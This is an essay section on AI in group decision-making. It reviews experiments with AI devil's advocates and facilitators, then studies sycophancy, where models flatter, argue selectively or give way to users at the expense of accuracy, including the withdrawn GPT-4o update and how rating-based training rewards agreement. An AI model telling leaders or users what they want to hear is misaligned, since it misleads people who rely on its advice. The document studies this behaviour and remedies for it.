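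An AI's lack of a career also has a drawback. Sorensen's president hesitated to overrule a cabinet officer because it would damage the officer's pride and usefulness. A leader has no such reason to hesitate over an AI, which cannot resign in protest, call an ally in Congress or refuse to carry out the policy. In George's terms, it may have excellent analytical resources but almost no bargaining power, which the White House would have to supply. It could do so by assigning a senior official to present the AI's objections and insist on an answer. The leader would then have a person to argue with, and the dissent would be authentic if that official had come to believe the objections.

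Nemeth's experiments also suggest some caution about instructing an AI to oppose the plan. Everyone in the room would know that it would have attacked any plan, so they would have the same reason to discount its objections that they have with a human devil's advocate. Officials might do better to give it the evidence without revealing which option the leader prefers and ask what it would recommend. If it then objected to the leader's preferred option, it would at least not be doing so on instruction, although people may not respond to it as they do to a colleague who has something at stake.

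## Can an AI dissenter improve a group's decision?

Researchers have begun to use language models in group discussions to play devil's advocate, draw out quiet members, or relay a junior member's objections. They can easily find out whether people like the result. Testing whether decisions improve requires a task with a right answer that a group could find but often misses, usually a hidden profile.

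### How a hidden profile works

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues used a recent version in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), asking groups of three to choose between three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate has ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members see the same four attributes, and each also sees two that the others do not. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member can see.

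| What the person can see | A | B | C | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four shared attributes alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Member 1: also mentorship and teaching | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Member 2: also funding and interdisciplinary work | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Member 3: also collaborations and research coverage | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

A vote before the discussion would split three ways. Member 2 has no reason to prefer A until both colleagues have shared their facts, because member 1's facts alone only make A look as good as B.

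Groups often fail to pool what their members know, even when everyone means well, partly because of probability. Suppose each member of a group of three has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so the discussion favours what everybody already knew. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer and to discount facts that count against it.

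In a hidden profile task, everyone who holds a piece of the answer is in the same chat. The clues about Soviet missiles in September 1962 were scattered in a similar way, but the people who held them were never in one conversation.

### Arguing with the majority, or with another machine

An early experiment with an AI devil's advocate used a different task with a known answer. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 groups, most with three members, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member read a defendant's profile and made a prediction, then saw the prediction of a statistical program called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case, and the majority's final view became its decision. RiskComp was right in 66 per cent of test cases, but in only 48 per cent of those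 involving Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. It did worse on these cases because the researchers had deliberately left such defendants out of its training data.

Chiang and colleagues built four devil's advocates on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Two argued against RiskComp's prediction, and two argued against the opinion most members had started with. One of each pair posted only three short criticisms at the start. The other checked every message and challenged the writer only if they had analysed the case in a way that supported the prediction it opposed.

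Of the four versions, only the one that kept replying and attacked RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate. The researchers scored each decision against other groups' results on the same case, in standard deviations, and averaged the scores over eight cases. Groups with this devil's advocate scored 0.135 higher than groups without one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269. The gain is small, and the interval barely excludes zero. If none of the four versions had any real effect, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 19 per cent. The gain also came mainly on the kinds of case RiskComp had been trained for, and no version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions.

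Attacking the majority's opinion did not significantly change accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were too weak to persuade people who had already agreed, or that members lost confidence and talked less. Discussions were indeed shorter when the interactive devil's advocate attacked the majority than when it attacked RiskComp. The lack of improvement in accuracy is discouraging because an AI meant to break up groupthink would have to attack the majority's opinion. But GPT-3.5 debated poorly. It repeated itself and kept asking about facts that the profiles did not contain, until one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". A current model would probably argue much better, so the null result is weak evidence about what one could do.

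The version that worked is still useful in government, where a minister may bring a forecast from his department's own system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) offers similar evidence for people who decide alone with advice from a panel of AIs. They relied too heavily on the panel when its members agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest of any condition. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 on a five-point scale, against 4.4 in groups with no devil's advocate. Schweiger's groups reacted to structured argument in much the same way in 1986. A leader who chose an AI critic by how pleasant the meetings were might well reject one that improved the group's decisions.

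### Speaking for the junior member

Chiang's participants were equals, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied a hierarchy in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They recruited 96 Koreans and put them in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had to choose a new team leader in one discussion and a contractor in another. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to favour a safe option and the junior reasons to favour a bold one. Everyone believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, although the researchers paid all participants the same.

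Each group held one discussion without an AI and one with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument, usually framed as a question, after every eight messages. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell that some of the AI's objections came from the junior.

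| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI argues on its own | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety, or feeling free to disagree (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI argued on its own, juniors felt less marginalised and liked both the discussion and its outcome better, though they did not feel safer. Some said the AI made the atmosphere more fluid, or that they no longer stood out as the only one who disagreed. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern in 12 groups and finds that the seniors were more satisfied too. Its safety scores for juniors with the AI are identical to those in the later paper, so it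 almost certainly describes the same groups and adds no independent confirmation.

The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it clearly lowered their sense of safety and their satisfaction, though each version of the AI had only 12 juniors. Juniors wrote longer messages with it but did not send more of them, and the increase in length was not significant once Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

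The interviews suggest why. Seniors often ignored the AI, and one of them said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did not hurt the junior when the AI had come up with the argument itself, but a junior who had supplied the argument watched the group dismiss it and could not defend it as their own without revealing that they were its source. One junior had expected an opinion to carry more weight coming from the AI, and felt intimidated when it did not. The AI's own counterarguments made this worse. Seniors noticed that it changed its position whenever the group's consensus changed, so it seemed to be objecting for the sake of it, and it presented the junior's sincere objections in the same voice.

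The channel was also awkward to use. Juniors had to write to the AI while following the discussion, then wait for its next turn, by which time the moment for the objection might have passed. Some found its paraphrases too formal. One wondered who would be responsible if a relayed argument changed the decision.

In effect, the system made authentic dissent look assigned, which would make it less useful if Nemeth's experiments are a guide. Other evidence suggests that people discount a machine's contributions because of their source. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups that mixed people with AI agents had to agree on a description. Participants were less willing to adopt the wording of partners they took for AI. The gap narrowed when agents made up a large share of the group, but a single AI at a cabinet table would not have that advantage.

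None of this rules out using an AI to carry a junior official's objection to the top. Lee and colleagues tested a live chat in which the AI presented a person's objections as its own, and the group had no reason to think they came from a human. An AI could instead send the president a note saying that an analyst disputes the count of enemy missiles, giving the analyst's reasons and offering to have the analyst answer questions. The president would then know that a person held the objection and could summon that person. But the note would also expose the analyst, or at least narrow the search, since few people know enough to dispute a missile count. Lee and colleagues think a disguised channel might still be justified, despite its drawbacks, where open dissent brings severe punishment. They suggest that senders should approve the wording and timing of each message, and that the group should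 have to respond to the AI's points before it votes.

The experiment could not show whether any decisions improved, because neither task had a right answer. About 80 per cent of the final choices matched the seniors' preferences. The AI that argued on its own left juniors more content with the discussions, even though the seniors still usually got their way. This resembles the "domestication" of dissenters that James Thomson saw in the Johnson administration.

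### Facilitators that do not know the answer

An AI can also try to improve a discussion without taking a side. In the largest of these experiments, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five a hidden profile about which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts. Counting each favourable fact as plus one and each unfavourable fact as minus one gave Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers had distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best on every member's own sheet.

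Some groups had no help, and some saw a short message encouraging them to share everything they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. The facilitators knew none of the facts. They were there to make sure that everyone spoke and to keep a tally of each city's pros and cons, and GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds. GPT-4o got groups to share more, mainly by drawing out the members who would have contributed least. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the groups' choices. Hearing more of the facts was not enough to move people away from a city they had all preferred from the start.

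Córdova and colleagues had more success with a facilitator that could also argue. They gave the hiring task to 138 groups of three. A third of the groups had no help, a third had an AI that wrote to each member privately, and a third had one that wrote to the whole group. The AI was GPT-5, and it worked in a loop:

1. Every ten seconds, the program checks the chat for a new message.
2. If it finds one, GPT-5 scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 by how much each would help at that moment. A summary scores higher when members are discussing several things at once or have lost track. A nudge scores higher when someone has been silent or vague. A devil's advocate message scores higher when the members agree quickly without looking at alternatives. Each scores lower if the group has just had one of the same kind.
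3. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that message in fewer than 75 words. If not, the program waits.
4. Before posting, the program checks the chat again. If somebody has written in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.

Suppose all three members write within a few minutes that C looks strong. GPT-5 might score a summary at 45, a nudge at 30 and a devil's advocate message at 85. It would then name C as the apparent choice, pick a rival option, and make the strongest case for it from what the members had said. It could not determine whether the rival was better, so it would have responded the same way to a group that had correctly settled on A.

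GPT-5 was not given the candidates' ratings, only what members wrote about the candidates. But its instructions listed which attributes each member had information about, so it could ask the right person about a candidate's teaching without having the rating itself. This is promising for governments because it suggests that an AI facilitator could help without access to every secret. Someone would still have to tell it which officials had worked on which questions.

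The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. Without help, 15 of 46 groups managed this, or 32.6 per cent. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did, or 56.5 per cent. The odds of success are the number of groups that succeeded divided by the number that failed, and the odds ratio compares the two conditions:

(26 ÷ 20) ÷ (15 ÷ 31) = 1.30 ÷ 0.484 = 2.69

Groups with an AI were about 1.7 times as likely to succeed (56.5 per cent against 32.6 per cent). The figure of 2.69 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. It is also a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 6.28, or 1.28 to 5.64 when the two AI conditions are combined.

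### What the devil's advocate contributed

The gain of 24 percentage points is the combined effect of summaries, nudges and devil's advocacy. Nearly every participant with an AI saw a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56 per cent of those who received private messages and 76 per cent of those whose AI wrote to the whole group. Nudges reached 22 and 59 per cent respectively. Córdova and colleagues did not test the parts separately, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the devil's advocacy helped, had no effect or did harm that the summaries offset. Comparing groups that received devil's advocate messages with groups that did not would not settle this either, because the program sent the messages to groups that were agreeing too quickly, and those groups probably already differed from the others.

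The AI also made groups agree more. Members sent nearly 60 per cent more messages endorsing a candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote rose more than fourfold (Córdova and colleagues report odds ratios of 4.11 and 4.75). Only one set of group counts fits these ratios, and those counts show what kind of agreement it was.

| | Unanimous for A | Unanimous for B or C | Not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
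| No AI | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| AI writes to each member | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| AI writes to the group | 26 | 12 | 8 |

When groups agreed, those without an AI were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 70 and 68 per cent for those with one. So the AI mostly helped otherwise divided groups agree, and hardly changed how often an agreed choice was correct. Unanimous mistakes also became slightly more frequent, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

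This is still an achievement if the groups that would have stayed divided were the harder cases. Members also seem to have learned more from one another. Groups whose AI wrote to everyone brought up an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups without an AI. But some groups chose A without the evidence to justify it. In 19 groups, no member had enough facts by the end of the discussion to tell that A was best. Six of the 11 with an AI still chose A unanimously, compared with one of the eight without. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the AI encouraging agreement as well as better reasoning.

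Agreement was part of the participants' goal, because they earned a bonus only if all three voted for the best candidate. A president may be better off with a divided group because, as George warned, unanimity can hide what the advisers disagreed about. If an AI facilitator had brought the ExComm to a common view on the last Saturday of the missile crisis, the group might well have settled on the majority's view that Kennedy should ignore the Turkish missiles.

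The members' initial opinions may also explain why this facilitator succeeded where the one built by Alsobay and colleagues did not. Members began the hiring task with three different favourites, one of which was right, whereas all five began the cities task with the same wrong one. The earlier experiment with four job candidates, which used no AI, showed how much such initial disagreement matters. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two AI experiments also differed in the model, group size and timing of the messages. If it is correct, the best result so far shows an AI helping people use a disagreement they already had. Groupthink is closer to the cities task, because the members of that group agreed from the start.

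### From a text chat to a cabinet

Most participants in these experiments were online workers who had never met, and none were officials. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the median discussion lasted 7.7 minutes, and groups exchanged an average of about 26 messages of eight words each. The members of a crisis cabinet talk for days, mostly aloud. They know one another's opinions and will have to work together afterwards. An AI would have to follow their conversation and find a way to interrupt. Members might learn over time to use its objections well, or they might tire of them, as some of Chiang's participants did within eight cases.

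The participants' motives also differed. Everyone in the hiring task gained by sharing what they knew, while an official in the bargaining that Allison described may gain by keeping quiet. A nudge can help someone who is shy or has forgotten a relevant fact, but Rusk had not forgotten the three warnings about the Bay of Pigs. If an AI had asked him whether he had anything to add, he would probably have politely said no. A more specific question, such as what his intelligence chief thought of the landing, would have been harder to evade, but only if the AI had known that the chief had an opinion.

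A hidden profile also gives the group a rule for weighing the facts. Once the members of a hiring group had pooled all ten attributes, they only had to count. The ExComm's members could have shared every fact and still disagreed about how much risk of war to accept to remove the missiles. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their facilitator would help when no single fact settles the matter. Their groups also had no leader who could overrule the rest. In the one experiment here that had a hierarchy, there was little sign that the AI shifted decisions away from the people in charge.

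Newer models might remove some of these obstacles. Chiang's null result on challenging the majority is the most likely to change, since it depended on the quality of the arguments. A better model would help less with seniors who ignore an AI because it is an AI. It might not help much with groups like those Alsobay and colleagues studied either, because human facilitators did not significantly improve those groups' choices.

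Córdova and colleagues describe a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others in which professionals from one company developed product ideas. People working alone with an AI did about as well as teams without one, but adding an AI to a team did not significantly improve its results. Developing products is very different from managing a crisis, but the result is a reason not to assume that gains seen in a chat between strangers will also appear among colleagues.

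The results should apply best to meetings well below cabinet level. Analysts from several agencies drafting an intelligence estimate share an aim, hold different facts, and often face a question that has a true answer. In September 1962, a facilitator that knew which subjects each analyst covered could have asked the shipping analysts why those lumber ships rode so high in the water, even if it did not suspect missiles.

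To find out what a devil's advocate adds, researchers could give some groups only the summaries and nudges and give others the devil's advocate as well. All members of a group should start from the same wrong option, one of them should have the final say, and some should gain if their own department's option wins. The researchers should count confident mistakes as carefully as correct answers. If the devil's advocate accounted for half of the 24-point gain, the experiment would need about 270 groups in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. With groups of three, it would need more than 1,600 people, which is feasible with online workers but not with senior officials.

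## Would an AI adviser tell leaders what they want to hear?

The AI in most of those group experiments had instructions to question people or argue with them. A minister who uses a chatbot to check a plan has usually given it no such instructions, and nobody else is there to notice what it leaves out. Language models tend to fit their answers to the user's apparent view at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Training can produce behaviour similar to that of Kennedy's advisers in 1961, even though a model has none of the reasons that kept them quiet.

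### Flattery, selective argument and giving way

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of the behaviors researchers have measured as sycophancy: agreement with false claims, approval of what users did in personal quarrels, support for their political opinions, and failure to question how they describe a situation. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. For someone who wants advice on a plan, the main dangers are that the AI will flatter them, argue selectively, or give way under pressure.

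Suppose Kennedy had asked a language model in March 1961 about moving the landing from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs. A flattering reply would have praised his caution. A selective reply would have said, correctly, that the new beach was remote and quiet, but left out its distance from the Escambray mountains. A model that gives way would have mentioned the distance, then apologised and dropped the point when Bissell told it his men could get there.

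Flattery is the easiest form of sycophancy to spot. Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). The assistants commented more favourably when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it.

Selective argument is harder to catch because every statement in it can be true, so an official who checked each fact could find nothing wrong. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, people try to work out the rule behind a series of numbers such as 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 becomes more confident, although the real rule may be any three rising numbers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*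 (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found that when an AI chose its information to suit the user's hypothesis, users became more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

To test whether assistants give way, Sharma and colleagues asked them factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. But a good adviser should sometimes change its mind. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three later models on mathematics and medicine and found that they changed toward the user's view in 58 per cent of cases. The change led to a correct answer in about 44 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15 per cent. Challenges that cited a source produced the highest rate of wrong answers, which is worrying in government, where every department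 can cite a report to support its view.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Applying that test requires knowing whether the claim was sound, and in a crisis often nobody does. An AI that endorsed the mistaken Cuba estimate of September 1962 might have been sycophantic, or it might have reached the same conclusion from the same files.

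### How training can reward agreement

Companies usually build an assistant in four steps:

1. They train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text.
2. They train it further on examples of good answers to users' requests, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.
3. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second program, the preference model, learns to predict these choices.
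4. The assistant writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

People who rate answers can reward agreement without meaning to. A rater with a mistaken belief may think a correction is wrong, and one who can't judge the content may choose the answer that sounds right. Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from human ratings published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

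A small bias in the ratings can in theory become a large one in the model. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56 per cent of the time. A standard preference model turns this into a difference in score:

ln(0.56 ÷ 0.44) = 0.24

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, β, that keeps the model close to where it started. Training that runs to completion multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer, here the agreeable one, by *e*^(0.24 ÷ β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold, so a model that gave each answer half the time before training would give the agreeable one about 92 per cent of the time afterwards.

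In real training, raters also reward accuracy and other qualities, so the effect on sycophancy is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select answers and to train a model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also got more truthful answers with the same preference model when the conversation it scored included an explicit request from the user for the truth. This suggests that developers can change what they reward without discarding human ratings.

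### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbade sycophancy.

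OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. This is the company's own account, but it is fairly believable because it embarrasses the company.

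A government could easily repeat the mistake by asking officials to rate each answer from its AI and tuning the system on their ratings. Much like the thumbs-up button, this would reward answers that please the people rating them. The government might not notice the problem, because satisfied officials would look like evidence that the system worked.

### Sycophancy before and after the ratings

Most sycophancy may begin before a model is trained on human ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine pairings of model and test, by an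 average of 4.2 percentage points.

Supervised fine-tuning therefore deserves more of the blame than it usually gets. In 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* also found that models agreed more with users' opinions as they grew larger and after they were trained to follow instructions. But the models that Yang and colleagues studied are small, and large companies train theirs differently. The GPT-4o update also shows that a badly chosen reward can make a model noticeably more sycophantic late in its development. Most plausibly, models learn to agree early, and later rewards can strengthen or weaken the habit.

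Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worked at Meta, found that people's preference for agreeable answers varies a great deal between datasets. They graded answers from three sets of human preferences and calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

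Giving a model information about its user can also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of an invented user just before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. It also rose when the models had first read a conversation with a different person, while a long stretch of ordinary analytical text lowered it slightly. A president's staff might want an AI to remember his speeches, past decisions and earlier questions so that its advice would fit his aims, but these results suggest that it would also agree with him more often when he was wrong.

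A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its old memoranda could make the model more likely to tell leaders what they want to hear, because some of the officials who wrote those memoranda did the same with their minister.

### Two experiments with different results

Even if an AI favours the user's view, its advice may not change what the user does. Two large research projects seem to have conflicting findings on whether it does.

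Myra Cheng and her colleagues studied personal advice in a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and published a larger version in *Science* in 2026. In the *Science* version, 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. That figure appears to average two differences in percentage points, which the preprint gives separately. On general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 47 points above the human rate of 39 per cent. On posts to a Reddit forum, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

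They then tested how such advice affects people in a live experiment, reported in the preprint. Each of 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic AI or one built not to be. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic AI believed more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, trusted their AI more, and were more inclined to use it again. In the published version, participants rated both kinds of AI equally objective, so they apparently could not tell when the AI was taking their side.

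The sycophantic AI also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and said less about that person's point of view. In a crisis between states, Janis wanted leaders to spend a whole session on the other side's point of view.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied other kinds of choices. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings, sharing $3 with a stranger and judging an economic policy. Participants read each task and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot behaved like an ordinary commercial product, while the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

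| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's arguments that supported the participant's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, yet it narrowed the gap between the two camps by 0.22 standard deviations. Each camp moved about half that distance, away from its initial leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect compared with having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the camps further apart.

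The ordinary chatbot probably helped because more than a third of its arguments went against the user's leaning. People have usually thought of the reasons for their own leaning, so an opposing argument is more likely to be new to them. In tasks with a right answer, participants who used this chatbot also made smaller errors than those who decided alone. The share of supporting arguments best predicted the chatbot's effect on choices, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

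Much of the disagreement between the two projects comes from what they compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one and had no group without an AI, so their experiment shows that the two AIs had different effects, but not whether the sycophantic one left people worse off than thinking alone. Conlon and Schwardmann could answer that question because some of their participants decided without a chatbot. Like Cheng and colleagues, they also found that the more sycophantic of their two chatbots left people closer to their first inclination.

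The tasks also differed. People who describe a quarrel with a friend want to think well of themselves, and the AI has only their account of what happened. Few people care whether they were right about a forecasting puzzle they first saw five minutes earlier, and a chatbot can provide useful information about forecasting. In a project that Conlon and Schwardmann cite, Rathje and others studied opinions on four divisive political issues and found that standard models had no effect, although models set up to agree or disagree sometimes did.

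Participants' preferences also differed between the two projects. Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like an adviser that is somewhat on their side but dislike one that agrees with everything they say.

No known study has tested sycophancy on heads of government or their staff. Cheng's experiment resembles the situation of a leader who has already defended a policy in public and would have to admit a mistake, as Johnson would have had to over Vietnam. Conlon and Schwardmann's is closer to that of a leader who faces a new problem with only a first inclination, as Kennedy had toward an air strike in October 1962. An AI would therefore do the most good before the leader had argued for the plan in front of other people.

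The alternative to an AI adviser is a group of human advisers who may be sycophantic themselves, and neither project compared an AI with them. An AI that gave 38 per cent of its arguments to the other side would have been a great improvement on most of Kennedy's advisers in April 1961. The risk is that a leader would listen to this moderately biased AI instead of someone like Fulbright.

### What an endorsement is worth

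An invented example shows what a leader can learn from an AI adviser that agrees too often. Suppose a president asks an AI about each of 200 plans, 100 good and 100 bad. An independent adviser endorses 80 per cent of the good plans and 20 per cent of the bad ones. A sycophantic adviser endorses 95 per cent of the good plans and 70 per cent of the bad ones. The table also includes an overcorrected adviser, which its developers trained so strongly against agreement that it endorses only 30 per cent of the good plans and 5 per cent of the bad ones.

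| Adviser | Plans it endorses | Chance that an endorsed plan is good | Chance that a plan it objects to is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 good, 20 bad | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Sycophantic | 95 good, 70 bad | 95 ÷ 165 = 58% | 30 ÷ 35 = 86% |
| Overcorrected | 30 good, 5 bad | 30 ÷ 35 = 86% | 95 ÷ 165 = 58% |

Before asking anyone, the president knows that a plan has an even chance of being good. The sycophantic adviser's endorsement raises this only to 58 per cent. If he approves whatever it endorses, he will carry out 70 bad plans, compared with 20 if he follows the independent adviser.

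The sycophantic adviser objects to only 35 of the 200 plans, but its objections deserve more attention than the independent adviser's. A president who knew both rates would give its approval almost no weight and treat an objection as a serious warning. In practice, after months of agreement, he may come to trust its approval and dismiss an unexpected objection as a malfunction. If he argues with the AI and it withdraws its objection, he loses the warning.

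The overcorrected adviser has the opposite fault. Its objections mean little because, like a devil's advocate, it objects to almost everything. Its approval would be valuable, but the president would rarely get it.

Officials can raise the chance of getting a bad plan approved by asking more than once. Suppose the sycophantic adviser has a 70 per cent chance of approving a bad plan each time. An official who asks three times will get at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97 per cent. With the independent adviser, which has a 20 per cent chance of approving the plan each time, the probability is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. These figures are too high because real attempts would not be fully independent, but a president should still ask how many times his staff ran the question.

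### How the question changes the answer

The president's staff can influence these rates by how they word their messages to the AI. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured the effect of wording. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects and turned each into ten statements with the same content. The statements varied in how certain the user sounded, whether the user wrote in the first person, and whether the claim was positive or negative. Two AI graders scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 15 for behaviour such as flattery and excessive agreement.

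Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Replies to statements were most sycophantic when the user claimed to be convinced, less so when the user only believed something, and least when the user made a plain statement. Writing "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "the user believes", but this difference was much smaller than the one between statements and questions.

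The researchers found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helped, but telling it to turn the user's statement into a question before answering helped more. The best results came from using two models, one to rewrite the statement as a question and another to answer the question without seeing the original statement. A White House aide could do the rewriting without any technical skill, changing "We are convinced that a blockade will make Khrushchev remove the missiles" to "Would a blockade make Khrushchev remove the missiles?" to keep the president's opinion out of the prompt.

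In the UK AI Security Institute's summary of *Ask Don't Tell*, the researchers caution that they used single exchanges and artificial prompts. The questions were about hobbies, relationships and health and had no clear right answer, so the experiment did not show that rewording made answers more accurate. Officials can also ask questions that assume a conclusion, such as "How should we carry out the air strike?", and the experiment did not test these.

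*SWAY* (2026) tests another remedy, having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This worked better than telling the model to avoid sycophancy, which could backfire. The method resembles dialectical inquiry and would be easy to build into a crisis procedure, since staff could submit each plan twice, once as the president's preference and once as an option he had rejected, and compare the replies.

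### Sycophancy in the newest models

Developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode, apparently with some success. In the UK institute's experiment, GPT-4o was clearly more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on sycophancy since Sonnet 4.6. It qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses; a model can also be too discouraging.

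Conlon and Schwardmann's results are less encouraging. They sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies and found that the average model favoured the user's side about as much as their ordinary chatbot did. Newer models were not clearly more sycophantic, though a steady decline would have been more reassuring. The two results may differ because the UK institute's graders looked mostly for flattery and agreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments. A company could make its model's tone more sober without making its choice of arguments more balanced.

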